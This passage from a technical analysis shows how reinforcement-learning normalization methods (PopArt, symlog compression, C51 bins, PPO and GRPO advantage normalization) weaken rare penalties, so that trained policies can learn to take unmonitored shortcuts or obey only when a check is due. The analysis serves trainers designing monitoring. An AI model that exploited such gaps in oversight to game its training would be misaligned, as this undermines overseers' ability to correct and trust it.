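Schaul and colleagues' own method divides errors by a scale based on all the rewards and returns the agent has seen, and it stayed stable on Asterix. Because this scale adjusts slowly after a first large reward, they also compute one from the current batch and use the larger of the two.

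### Gradients and scores on Atari

Van Hasselt and colleagues set the tracking rate to 0.0001 for their Atari experiments, so the limit was 100. They recorded the length of the gradient during training on all 57 games and took each game's median. With PopArt, 95% of these medians fell roughly between 1 and 20, a range of less than two orders of magnitude. The range was almost four orders of magnitude with clipping and more than six with neither method.

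That narrow range let one learning rate work across the games without clipping. PopArt and clipping scored about the same on the median game, but PopArt's human-normalized score was 34 percentage points higher on average because its scores on a few games were enormously better.

Normalizing value targets has also helped in tests where values were large. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, multiplied every reward by 1,000 and trained A2C, a standard actor-critic learner. A2C scored 0.002 without PopArt and 0.996 with it, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the best possible. PopArt didn't help when the rewards were very small. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports that normalizing value targets never hurt training and was critical in a task whose returns ranged from below −200 to 0. In both cases the rewards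 were large throughout, which is easier to handle than a single large penalty among small gains.

### One agent for many tasks

In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained a single agent on all 57 Atari games at once. They started from IMPALA, an actor-critic system that collects experience on many machines in parallel. Their version keeps a separate mean, standard deviation and value output for each game, while all the games share one policy. The policy doesn't receive the name of the game and must infer it from the screen.

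They report the median score across games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player.

| Agent | Clipped rewards | Unclipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with PopArt | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Without clipping or PopArt, the agent learned nothing on at least half of the games. Separate value outputs also make the network larger, so Hessel and colleagues trained a version with them but without normalization. It scored slightly below plain IMPALA, which suggests the gain came from the rescaling. Separate outputs can help in other settings. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave the critic a separate output for each training level of a game and raised average scores on new levels by 40.8%.

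Hessel and colleagues also divide the advantage by σ before updating the policy, so the rescaling affects the policy as well as the value estimates. For the half-and-half policy in the shortcut example, this changes the advantage of a catch from −995.5 to −14.1. It is still −14.1 if F rises to 1,000,000. With a learning rate of 0.01, the catch lowers the probability of a shortcut from 50% to 48.2%, compared with 0.7% in the bare version in the first section. The updates for unchecked shortcuts shrink by the same factor, so the penalty still deters on average. A trainer could speed up learning by raising the learning rate, but not by raising F.

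These figures assume that the statistics already reflect the penalty. Hessel and colleagues update the statistics after the gradient step, but Proposition 2 requires updating them before it. A first catch after a long quiet period is therefore normalized with the old, small σ, and the limit doesn't apply to it. Hessel and colleagues note that updating the statistics first would rescale updates sooner, but they found this unnecessary. Their agent also limited the size of the gradient separately.

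PopArt keeps separate statistics for each task. *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets* (van Hasselt and Hessel, 2018) describes the aim as making the agent judge the games to be "of equal learning value", whatever their reward scales. This is useful when the scales are arbitrary, as they are in Atari. But if a trainer makes the penalties in one task severe because violations there matter more, the normalization removes the extra weight. Multiplying all of that task's rewards by ten also multiplies its σ by ten, so the policy updates stay the same.

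The deterrence can disappear completely if the checks form a task of their own. Suppose 99% of training episodes come from an unmonitored task, where a shortcut always earns 1, and 1% come from a monitored task, where it always earns −1,000. Obeying earns 0 in both, and the policy can't tell them apart. On a common scale, the average reward for a shortcut is −9.01, as before. With separate statistics and a policy that takes the shortcut half the time, σ is 0.5 in the first task and 500 in the second. The normalized advantage of a shortcut is +1 in the first and −1 in the second, and the average is

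0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = +0.98

Reward clipping gave the same figure, and F again has no effect on it. The policy learns to take the shortcut unless more than half of the episodes are monitored.

*SHRED* (2026), a method for training simulated road users, uses the same per-group approach, with separate PopArt statistics for each type of road user. A trainer who wants one group or task to count for more has to weight its updates after normalization or train on it more often.

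Another option is to scale each task's rewards by a fixed number. *ARROW* (2026), which trains one agent on a series of Atari games, multiplies the rewards by constants ranging from 0.001 for Crazy Climber to 1 for Boxing so that the games with the highest returns don't dominate the updates. The constants come from earlier runs on each game and don't change during training, so if the trainer later makes a penalty ten times larger, it stays ten times larger after scaling.

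## Compressed value targets and fixed value ranges

PopArt divides every target by the same number, so a penalty of −1,000 stays a thousand times as large as a gain of 1. Other methods apply a fixed nonlinear function that leaves small values almost unchanged and compresses large ones. Because the function never changes during training, there are no running statistics to go out of date. It also keeps −1,000 distinct from −1,000,000. But a learner that compresses outcomes before averaging them badly underestimates rare, severe penalties.

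### Two compression formulas

Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, introduced a square-root formula for a DQN-style Atari agent. Instead of clipping rewards, their agent compresses the values:

h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz

Here sign(z) is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, and ε is 0.01. The linear term εz stops the inverse function, which converts values back, from becoming too steep. Without that term, a gain of 1 becomes 0.41 and a penalty of −1,000 becomes −30.6.

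The network's estimates are in compressed units. To build a target, the algorithm expands the estimate for the next situation, adds the reward in ordinary units, and compresses the sum:

target = h(r + γ × h⁻¹(max Q(next)))

The full agent beat an average human on 40 of 42 games. When Pohlen and colleagues removed the compression in a test on six games, training stayed stable but scores fell significantly. Replacing the compression with PopArt also gave much worse results. They suspect this happened because their training data included human demonstrations, so very large rewards arrived before PopArt's statistics had adapted.

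The symmetric logarithm, or symlog, compresses much harder:

symlog(z) = sign(z) × ln(|z| + 1)

Symlog turns 1 into 0.69 and −1,000 into −6.9. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) used it in DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on experience imagined with that model. They chose symlog because training with squared error can diverge on large targets, learning with the Huber loss is too slow, and normalizing targets with running statistics keeps changing the problem the network has to solve. DreamerV3 used the same settings on more than 150 tasks and was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data.

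### What happens to a rare penalty

In the shortcut example nothing follows the action, so each target is simply the compressed reward, and the estimate settles at the average of those targets. With the square root (and no linear term), that average is

0.99 × 0.414 + 0.01 × (−30.64) = +0.104

which converts back to about +0.22. With symlog it is

0.99 × 0.693 + 0.01 × (−6.909) = +0.617

which converts back to about +0.85. The true average is −9.01. Obeying still has a value of 0, so both learners take the shortcut.

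A larger penalty helps because neither formula has an upper limit. The table shows how large F must be before the shortcut's estimated value falls below zero.

| Check probability p | True average | Square root | Symlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 21 | 511 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1,764 | 6 × 10²⁹ |
| 0.001 | 999 | 172,000 | 5 × 10³⁰⁰ |

With the square root, a trainer who checks a tenth as often needs a penalty roughly a hundred times as large. With symlog, the required penalty grows exponentially as checks become rarer, and the last entry is far too large for 32-bit arithmetic.

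The linear term matters even though its coefficient is small. With ε = 0.01, the shortcut's estimate is only about +0.03, and a penalty of 1,053 is enough to make it negative. For penalties beyond about 10,000, the linear term is larger than the square root, so Pohlen's formula compresses extreme penalties much less than a pure square root would.

In economic terms, compression makes the learner risk-seeking over losses, as Becker thought actual offenders were. Doubling the probability of a check doubles the penalty's contribution to the compressed average, while doubling the size of the penalty, F, raises that contribution by about 40% with the square root and 10% with symlog.

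The effect is reversed for gains. *General non-linear Bellman equations* (van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues, 2019) compares an action that always leads to a situation worth 1 with a gamble that leads to a situation worth 2/p with probability p and otherwise ends the episode. The gamble is worth twice as much on average. But if p = 0.01 and the learner compresses values with a square root, it chooses the safe action, because that action has a compressed value of 0.41 and the gamble only 0.13.

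### Why certain penalties survive compression

If a check catches every shortcut, every target is −30.6, so the average is too, and the inverse function returns exactly −1,000. Pohlen and colleagues prove more generally that any strictly increasing h leaves the best policy unchanged in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. They acknowledge that with random outcomes the learner may converge to different values. Their proof of convergence covers only discount factors below a bound, which is about 0.02 for their formula, while their agent used 0.999.

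A penalty can be effectively random even when the environment is not. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) gives an example from the Atari game Pong, where the timing of a reward depends on internal data that the agent can't see. Similarly, if a trainer inspects every hundredth answer and the learner can't tell which answers will be inspected, the penalty behaves like a random one with p = 0.01. If the learner can tell, each case is deterministic and the compression does no harm, but the learner will obey only when a check is due.

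Atari scores are weak evidence of how well a method handles rare penalties, because most of the randomness in those games comes from the agent's limited view and few games combine small gains with rare, severe losses.

*Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) describes a partial remedy. The algorithm first moves the estimate a small fraction of the way toward the target in ordinary units, then compresses the result and takes a second small step in compressed units. The logarithm is nearly a straight line over a short distance, so most of the averaging happens before the compression can distort it. The algorithm also learns gains and losses separately, because an ordinary logarithm can't take negative numbers. Van Seijen and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values if the first fraction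 shrinks to zero.

The Atari experiments kept that fraction at 0.1, which is much too large for the shortcut example. One catch would still move the estimated loss by about 100, although the average loss is only 10. With those settings, the shortcut's estimate would settle near +0.95. A fraction of 0.01 would bring it to about −4.8, and 0.001 to about −8.5.

### Predicting a distribution over bins

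Another approach replaces the single value estimate with a set of probabilities. The designer chooses a row of bins, each standing for one possible value, and the network predicts a probability for each. A target between two bins counts partly toward both. With bins at every whole number, for example, a target of 3.7 puts a weight of 0.3 on bin 3 and 0.7 on bin 4. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is smallest when each bin's predicted probability equals the average weight that targets put on it.

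This limits the size of an update without necessarily limiting the penalty. The gradient of the loss with respect to each bin's output score is the predicted probability minus the target's weight, so it always lies between −1 and 1. A catch with F = 1,000,000 therefore produces a gradient of about the same size as one with F = 1,000. The two differ in which bin gains probability. If the bins near −1,000 end up with a total probability of 1%, they correctly contribute −10 to the average.

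Whether the estimate is correct depends on when the algorithm converts back to ordinary units. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a game-playing agent that plans with a learned model. MuZero uses 601 bins, one for each whole number from −300 to 300, in units of Pohlen's square-root formula with ε = 0.001. It takes the average bin as the network's output, then converts that average back to ordinary units. For the shortcut this gives about +0.20, so the bins don't correct the error.

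MuZero's bins also impose a limit of 300 compressed units, or about 58,700 ordinary ones. If the check probability is below roughly 0.14%, no penalty within that range can make the shortcut's estimated value negative. MuZero's search also rescales values, setting the lowest value found so far to 0 and the highest to 1. If a search compares only obeying and a shortcut that already looks worse, obeying gets 1 and the shortcut gets 0, however large F is.

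The first version of the DreamerV3 paper spaces 255 bins evenly from −20 to 20 in symlog units, averages them and then converts the result to ordinary units, which gives +0.85 for the shortcut. A later revision converts the bin positions to ordinary units before averaging, which gives the correct −9.01. The revised bins are close together near zero and far apart at the extremes. They reach about ±485 million, which is enough to cover any plausible penalty.

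The table compares the estimates for the shortcut at p = 0.01. The MuZero figure for the larger penalty assumes that the code moves any value outside the range to the last bin.

| Method | F = 1,000 | F = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True average | −9.01 | −9,999 |
| Pohlen's square root, ε = 0.01 | +0.03 | −4,413 |
| MuZero, ε = 0.001 | +0.20 | −11.8 |
| DreamerV3, first version | +0.85 | +0.73 |
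| DreamerV3, revised version | −9.01 | −9,999 |
| Bins from −10 to 10, uncompressed | +0.89 | +0.89 |

### A fixed range as a cap

The last row of the table describes C51, the algorithm that made bins popular for value learning. Bellemare and colleagues gave it 51 evenly spaced bins from −10 to 10, a range they chose after trying it on five games. If a target falls outside the range, C51 moves it to the nearest end. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined C51 with five other improvements to DQN and kept the same bins and range.

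*A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that spreading targets over neighboring bins doesn't change the average as long as every return fits inside the range. Clipping returns that fall outside the range changes the average a great deal. A penalty of −1,000 becomes −10, and the shortcut's estimate is +0.89, the same as with a reward clip at [−10, 10]. The original C51 also clips rewards to [−1, 1], so removing only that clip would still leave the penalty capped at −10.

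The two caps differ in longer tasks, because C51's limit applies to the whole return. Suppose that obeying leads to a return of 8, an unchecked shortcut to 9, and a caught one to −10. Being caught lowers the shortcut's return by 19, so the trainer has to check more than one shortcut in 19 to deter them, compared with one in 11 when obeying was worth 0. Penalties deter most when ordinary returns are close to the top of the range.

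Bellemare and colleagues knew that the range makes all extreme returns equivalent. They were surprised that C51 did very well with it, while similar clipping of values made ordinary DQN significantly worse in most games. C51's median score across 57 games was 178% of a human's, compared with 79% for DQN.

A trainer could widen the range, but this makes small differences in value harder to learn. With 51 bins from −1,000 to 1,000, the bins are 40 apart. The target for obeying puts all its weight on the bin at 0, while the target for an unchecked shortcut puts 97.5% there and 2.5% on the bin at 40. The network would have to learn this difference of 2.5 percentage points to represent the shortcut's gain at all. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticizes C51 for needing many bins and a new range whenever the size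 of the rewards changes, and notes that later methods often learn quantiles of the return instead.

Bins have remained popular because they make training more reliable. *Stop Regressing* (2024) compares several bin-based losses with squared error on Atari. The best was HL-Gauss, which spreads each target over several nearby bins in a bell shape. It beat C51 even though it doesn't try to learn the distribution of returns. When agents learned from a fixed dataset, those trained with squared error got worse with prolonged training, while those trained with HL-Gauss or C51 stayed mostly stable. The benefit therefore seems to come from the loss rather than from a narrow range, so a designer could keep it while using a range wide enough to include a large penalty.

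### Percentile scaling in DreamerV3

DreamerV3 can weaken a penalty's effect on the policy even when the value estimate is accurate, because it rescales returns again before updating the policy. It measures the difference S between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in each batch, smooths S over time, and divides returns by the larger of S and 1.

Hafner and colleagues preferred percentiles to the standard deviation because a few unusually easy episodes could inflate the standard deviation and shrink the normalized returns from other episodes. The minimum of 1 stops the algorithm from magnifying noise when rewards are sparse.

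Rare penalties are outliers too, so they have no effect on the scale. If the world model imagines caught and unchecked shortcuts as separate events, then for the policy that uses the shortcut half the time, catches make up 0.5% of returns, the 5th percentile is 0 and the 95th is 1. The divisor is therefore 1, so the penalty stays at −1,000, or at −1,000,000 if F = 1,000,000. PopArt reduced both penalties to about −14.

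This changes abruptly once catches make up more than 5% of returns. If checks catch 20% of shortcuts, catches make up 10% of returns, so the 5th percentile is −1,000 and S is 1,001. Dividing by S shrinks the penalty to about −1 and the gain to about 0.001. Their ratio is unchanged, so obeying is still better, but a larger F no longer makes the update larger.

If the world model's observations don't distinguish caught shortcuts from unchecked ones, the model predicts the average reward for every shortcut, which is −9.01 with the revised bins. Half of the imagined returns are then −9.01 and half are 0, so S is 9.01 and the scaled returns are −1 and 0. They are also −1 and 0 if F is 1,000,000. Severity matters only when shortcuts fall below 5% of imagined returns, because the divisor then drops to 1. With the first version's bins, the predicted reward is +0.85 and the policy learns to take the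 shortcut.

### Designs in use in 2025 and 2026

Both DreamerV3 and C51's fixed range are still in use. *DreamerV3 for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) uses DreamerV3 to control traffic lights, and Murphy lists a successor, DreamerV4. *Plasticine* (2025), a framework for studying how networks keep their ability to learn, describes C51 with its usual fixed bins. The sample code in a 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moves out-of-range targets to the nearest end of the range, as the original C51 algorithm did.

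*Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) uses the same rule in a method that learns from recorded data. The method adds the rewards from several steps to the predicted value of what follows, then applies the limit to the total. With a range of −10 to 10, a sequence containing one penalty of −1,000 would get the same target as a sequence containing five, and ordinary rewards along the way would make no difference.

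## Advantage normalization in PPO

A penalty that gets past the reward clip at full size still has to pass through the advantage, and most PPO code rescales advantages just before it updates the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual formula:

Ã = (A − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the advantages in the current batch, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Advantage normalization computes new statistics for every batch, whereas PopArt's running statistics cover thousands of past targets.

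PPO implementations often normalize advantages over a small batch. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) describes how OpenAI's original PPO code does this. The code collects experience, computes an advantage for every step, shuffles the data, splits them into minibatches and normalizes the advantages in each minibatch separately. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) lists default settings close to those of OpenAI's code, with 2,048 steps per round of data collection and 64 per minibatch.

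Only the policy loss uses the normalized advantages. The critic is still trained on the original targets, which include a penalty of −1,000 at full size unless another step shrinks it.

### Scale and outliers

As with PopArt, multiplying every reward in a batch by 10 leaves the policy update unchanged. The returns become ten times larger, and so do the value estimates once the critic has adjusted. A, μ and σ are then all ten times larger, so the factor cancels (apart from the negligible ε).

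The formula also limits how far a single sample can stand out. Let x be the normalized advantage of one sample among N. All N normalized advantages add up to 0, and their squares add up to N. The other N − 1 must therefore add up to −x. Their squares have the smallest possible sum, x²/(N − 1), when they are all equal. So

x² + x²/(N − 1) ≤ N

which simplifies to |x| ≤ √(N − 1). For N = 64, the limit is about 7.9. PopArt's limit on normalized targets is the same if its tracking rate is 1/N.

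To see what this does to the shortcut example, take a policy with a single weight, the log-odds of taking the shortcut, and a batch of 64 answers, of which exactly 32 take it. At 50%, raising the log-odds by a small amount raises log π(shortcut) by half that amount and lowers log π(obey) by the same. The average policy gradient for the batch, which can be called its push, is therefore

push = 0.25 × (average reward for shortcuts − average reward for obeying) / σ

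A positive advantage makes the shortcut more likely. The critic's estimate cancels because every answer starts from the same state. Without normalization, the formula is the same except that it doesn't divide by σ.

The table shows a batch in which a check catches one of the 32 shortcuts.

| Penalty size F | Caught shortcut, normalized | Unchecked shortcut, normalized | Obeying, normalized | Push | Push without normalization |
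|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.77 | 1.003 | −0.885 | +0.44 | +0.23 |
| 10 | −7.42 | 0.482 | −0.236 | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| 100 | −7.93 | 0.167 | 0.086 | −0.043 | −0.54 |
| 1,000 | −7.94 | 0.130 | 0.122 | −0.061 | −7.6 |
| 1,000,000 | −7.94 | 0.12599 | 0.12598 | −0.063 | −7,812 |

The normalized penalty stops growing once F reaches about 100, but a larger F still outweighs everything else in the batch, because the other differences shrink. The normalized advantages of an unchecked shortcut and obeying differ by only 0.008 when F is 1,000, and by 0.000008 when F is 1,000,000. Any other reward differences in the batch, such as those between correct and incorrect answers, would shrink by the same factor.

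Normalization removes the penalty's extra weight relative to other batches. A batch with one catch pushes the policy about 30 times as hard as a batch with none before normalization (−7.6 against +0.25), but only about an eighth as hard after it (−0.061 against +0.5).

### The shortcut example with 64 answers

When p = 0.01, the chance that a batch with 32 shortcuts contains no catch is 0.99³², or about 72%. Half the rewards in such a batch are 1 and half are 0, so σ is 0.5. The normalized advantages are +1 for the shortcut and −1 for obeying, and the push is +0.5.

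About 23% of batches contain one catch and push back with 0.061. Nearly 4% contain two and push back with 0.088. The average over all batches is

0.725 × 0.5 − 0.234 × 0.061 − 0.037 × 0.088 − … ≈ +0.34

and the program learns to take the shortcut. Without normalization, the average push is 0.25 × (−9.01), or −2.25. Raising F to 1,000,000 still gives +0.34.

σ is about 0.5 in batches without a catch and 124 or more in batches with one, so dividing by σ shrinks the evidence against the shortcut hundreds of times more than the evidence in its favor. If σ were the same for every batch, dividing by it would only change the effective learning rate.

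More checking helps. If batches have 64 answers and half take the shortcut, the average update starts to discourage the shortcut once checks catch nearly 6% of the answers that take it. Without normalization, catching 0.1% is enough.

### Larger batches

With larger batches, fewer of them contain no catch. The next table keeps p = 0.01, F = 1,000 and the half-and-half policy.

| Batch size N | Batches with no catch | Average push |
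|---|---|---|
| 64 | 72% | +0.34 |
| 256 | 28% | +0.11 |
| 512 | 8% | +0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | −0.03 |
| 4,096 | about one in a billion | −0.03 |

With 4,096 answers, a typical batch contains about 20 catches, and σ stays close to its long-run value of 70.6. Normalization then acts like a change in the learning rate, and the average push is close to −2.25/70.6. The average push changes sign at a batch size of about 560.

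The general rule is that severity can replace checking only if the normalization window, meaning the data that determine μ and σ, usually contains a caught violation. It is possible to be more exact about "usually". Let q be the share of answers that take the shortcut, and suppose F is very large. A batch without a catch pushes toward the shortcut with a strength of √(q(1 − q)). The other batches push back with roughly (1 − q)√(qp) on average. The penalty wins when

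share of batches with no catch < √((1 − q)p)

approximately. For q = 0.5 and p = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 7%.

F doesn't appear in this condition, and the right-hand side falls as checks become rarer. At p = 0.01, the trainer needs an average of 2.6 catches per batch, and at p = 0.001 about 3.8, which takes a batch of around 7,600 answers. Unlike Becker's enforcer, a PPO trainer who cuts the check probability has to enlarge the batch by a slightly larger factor, so the number of catches per update doesn't fall.

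The window and the batch can differ in size, however. A trainer could compute μ and σ over all 2,048 answers from one round of data collection before splitting them into minibatches of 64. At p = 0.01, almost every round would contain a catch, and the average push would be about −0.03. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the noisy statistics of small minibatches as one reason PPO often trains more steadily with large batches.

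The limit on normalized advantages depends mostly on the number of answers, not the number of tokens. Code for language models may compute an advantage for every token, so 64 answers of 500 tokens supply 32,000 numbers, for which the formal limit is 179. But if all the tokens in an answer share the same advantage and the answers are equally long, the mean and standard deviation are the same as for 64 single numbers. If only one answer is caught, its normalized advantage therefore still can't go below −7.9.

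The distribution of the checks also matters. Suppose a trainer still checks 1% of shortcuts, but inspects every answer in one batch out of 100. In the inspected batch, all 32 shortcuts earn −1,000 and the push is −0.5. In each of the other 99 batches the push is +0.5, so the average across all 100 is +0.49. Concentrating the checks this way is worse than checking at random, because normalization scales the inspected batch down to match the others. Separate PopArt statistics for monitored and unmonitored tasks failed in the same way.

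### When the policy has nearly learned to obey

As with PPO's reward scaling, deterrence can weaken during training, because fewer shortcuts are caught as the model takes fewer of them. A window that is large enough at the start can therefore become too small. With 4,096 answers per batch and p = 0.01, updates push the model back toward the shortcut, on average, once fewer than about 6% of answers take it. Training would then tend to hold the shortcut rate near 6%, and a larger F would barely lower it.

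The problem is clearest in small batches. Suppose 63 of the 64 answers in a batch avoid the shortcut, and one takes it without being caught. Only that answer has a nonzero reward, so its normalized advantage is +7.9, the maximum for a batch of that size. If a check had caught it, the advantage would have been −7.9. Normalization therefore gives a gain of 1 and a penalty of 1,000 the same weight, and the gain is 99 times as common. Clipping rewards to [−1, 1] also had this effect.

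Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, object to advantage normalization for a related reason. As a policy approaches the optimal one, its advantages should shrink toward zero, and so should its updates. Dividing the advantages by a small σ prevents this and turns estimation noise into a large training signal.

They also point out that subtracting the mean can reverse signs. This happens in the shortcut example if the critic is accurate. In a batch with no catch, obeying has an advantage of +4.5, because the critic has learned from earlier penalties to predict a reward of −4.5. Taking the shortcut has an advantage of +5.5. Subtracting the mean of 5.0 makes the advantage of obeying negative, so the update makes obeying less likely.

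Wang, Wang and Zhu (2026) make the same point about signs in robot training in *Outcome-Balanced PPO and Policy-Induced Flow Rectification for Flow-Based VLA Policies*. Instead of subtracting a shared mean, they scale positive and negative advantages separately, so that both groups have the same average magnitude and every advantage keeps its sign.

This doesn't preserve the effect of a rare penalty of 1,000. In a batch of 64 with one catch, the scaling shrinks the catch from −995 to −20 and makes the positive advantages four times larger. The batch then pushes toward the shortcut by about +0.7, even though it contains a catch. With F = 1,000,000, the same batch pushes strongly against the shortcut, because the method doesn't bring every batch to a common scale. A severe enough penalty can therefore still discourage the shortcut, but it must be much larger than it would be without the scaling.

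### Tests with and without normalization

Advantage normalization is so routine that papers often don't mention it. Engstrom and colleagues don't include it in their list of nine additions to PPO. Tests of its effect have produced conflicting results.

In an early study on simulated robots, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five movement tasks with randomly chosen settings, and compared the best results for each choice. Normalizing advantages per minibatch made little difference, but normalizing the critic's targets had a large effect, helping on most tasks and hurting on one.

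Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, found that advantage normalization raised scores on some movement tasks and lowered them on others. They interpret the normalization as a step size that changes during training. In some tasks σ fell quickly and then leveled off, which made the steps larger, and in others it rose gradually, which made them smaller.

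The strongest evidence against advantage normalization comes from Wijmans, Essa and Batra's *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (2020). They trained agents to navigate scanned buildings and scored them from 0 to 100 on whether they succeeded and how direct their route was. In one setting, agents with a small vision network and an ordinary color camera averaged 11.2 with normalization and 63.2 without it. For agents with a larger network, normalization made no significant difference to the best score, but performance sometimes collapsed briefly during training.

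These rewards are closer to the shortcut example than the rewards in most other tests are. The agent earned a bonus of up to 10 for stopping at the goal and only small amounts for each step along the way. Wijmans and colleagues suspected that dividing by a small σ early in training caused harmful jumps, or that minibatch statistics were too noisy later on. They tried keeping σ at 1 or above and taking the statistics from a running average. The small-network agents then scored 61.8, but training still became unstable later, so neither suspicion fully explains the instability.

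Only the running average would help with a rare penalty. A floor of 1 on σ halves the push from batches in which nothing is caught, but the average in the 64-answer example would still be +0.16. A running average over several thousand answers would keep σ near 70 in every batch, so the penalty would work as a deterrent.

In a much larger experiment, reported in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) ran PPO more than 4.3 million times on five movement tasks, with 625 combinations of settings for each version. They turned off reward scaling and clipping to isolate the effect of each kind of normalization. Per-minibatch advantage normalization improved the scores of agents tuned separately for each task. It also made that tuning more important, although the gain in performance was larger than the increase in sensitivity.

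Advantage normalization has mostly made little difference in language models. *Magistral (2025)*, Mistral AI's report on a reasoning model, compares normalizing within minibatches, normalizing within groups of answers to one prompt, and not normalizing. It found no significant differences, and the developers kept the minibatch version. *To Critic Or Not To Critic (2026)* reports that dividing by a group's standard deviation also changed scores very little in most control tasks.

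*SeeUPO (2026)*, a method for training language-model agents, uses batch-level normalization by default because it gave the best overall results. On AppWorld, a test of agents operating everyday apps, it averaged 63.6%, against 62.4% for group-level normalization. On a second tool-use test, group-level normalization scored 0.2 points higher. The paper also argues that batch-level normalization, unlike group-level, preserves the method's convergence guarantee. That is plausible when μ and σ are nearly the same in every batch, but when they vary, a rare penalty can reverse the average update, as the 64-answer example shows.

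Qi and colleagues, by contrast, recommend leaving out advantage normalization by default. They trained a small language model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should get nearly full marks. Removing normalization gave a similar training reward and better results on a separate competition test. With normalization, the largest advantages kept growing as the policy approached perfect scores. On a dataset of about 40,000 problems, removing normalization brought only modest gains, perhaps because training had not yet converged.

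None of these experiments varied the size of a rare penalty. The mathematics rewards were 0 or 1, so no single answer could be an extreme outlier before normalization. A finding that normalization makes little difference in such tasks is very weak evidence of how it affects a penalty of −1,000 applied once in a hundred violations.

### Reasons to keep it

The main argument for normalization, as for clipping and PopArt, is that one learning rate should suit more tasks. Adkins and colleagues mention that normalization should also make it easier to set the strength of the entropy bonus, a term in the loss that rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. Their results cast some doubt on the learning-rate argument, since normalized agents depended more on careful tuning.

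Normalization also protects the policy from a single bad reward. In the bare version of the shortcut example, one catch reduced the probability of a shortcut from 50% to 0.7%. That drop may be welcome if the catch is genuine, but it would damage a good policy if the check made a mistake or the penalty came from a bug. The limit of 7.9 would prevent most of that damage.

A trainer can keep much of this protection without losing the penalty by dividing advantages by a fixed number, or by a standard deviation from a window long enough to contain several catches. For example, a fixed divisor of 70 turns the catch into −14.2 and an unchecked shortcut into +0.08 in every batch. With the same divisor, a penalty of 1,000,000 would make the catch's scaled advantage a thousand times as large, so the trainer has to choose F with the divisor in mind.

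## Normalizing within groups of answers in language-model training

PPO code usually normalizes advantages over a minibatch of answers to many prompts. GRPO, which many developers use to train reasoning models, normalizes over a small group of answers to a single prompt, often eight or sixteen. If only one violation in a hundred is penalized, few groups that small will contain a penalty.

For each prompt, the model writes G answers, and a checker or reward model scores each of them. The advantage of answer i is

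Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every token in the answer gets that same advantage. The group mean takes the place of PPO's critic.

A single outlier's advantage can be at most √(G − 1) in magnitude, as in a PPO batch, so with eight answers no advantage can go below −2.65. If all eight take the shortcut and a check catches one, the caught answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each, whether F is 1 or 1,000,000.

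With p = 0.01, only 7.7% of groups of eight shortcuts include at least one that is caught. In the other 92.3%, every answer earns a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Even when a check catches one of the eight answers in a group, the update doesn't teach the model to avoid the shortcut if all eight took it. Advantages within a group add up to zero, so the seven small pushes toward the shortcut cancel the one large push away from it. The update moves the model away only from whatever else set the caught answer apart, such as its wording. That difference is noise if the checks are random, but if they catch clumsy shortcuts more often than subtle ones, the update favors subtle shortcuts.

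The model can learn that obeying is better only from groups that contain both choices. Consider groups with four shortcuts and four obeying answers, with the push on the log-odds of the shortcut measured as before. In about 96% of these groups, checks catch none of the shortcuts, and the push is 0.5 toward the shortcut. When checks catch one, the push is 0.19 away from it. The average is +0.47, compared with +0.34 for the PPO batch of 64 and −2.25 without normalization. However large F is, the average push turns against the shortcut only when checks catch about a quarter of the answers that take it.

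### Why the penalty cancels

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula for the update from one group when rewards have only two levels. They use 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, but the result holds for any two levels. Suppose k of the G answers earn a and the rest earn −F. The standard deviation is then

(a + F) × √(k(G − k)) / G

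Dividing by it gives the better answers an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and the worse ones −√(k/(G − k)). The gap between the rewards, a + F, was in both the numerator and the denominator, so it has disappeared. Averaging over the group gives

update = √(k(G − k)) / G × (s₊ − s₋)

where s₊ is the average gradient of log π for the better answers and s₋ is the same average for the worse ones. The difference s₊ − s₋ sets the direction. The factor in front sets the strength, and it equals the standard deviation of the group's right-or-wrong marks, so Bay and Yearick call the formula the group-standard-deviation identity. For G = 8, the factor is 0.5 when the answers split evenly and 0.33 when one differs from the other seven.

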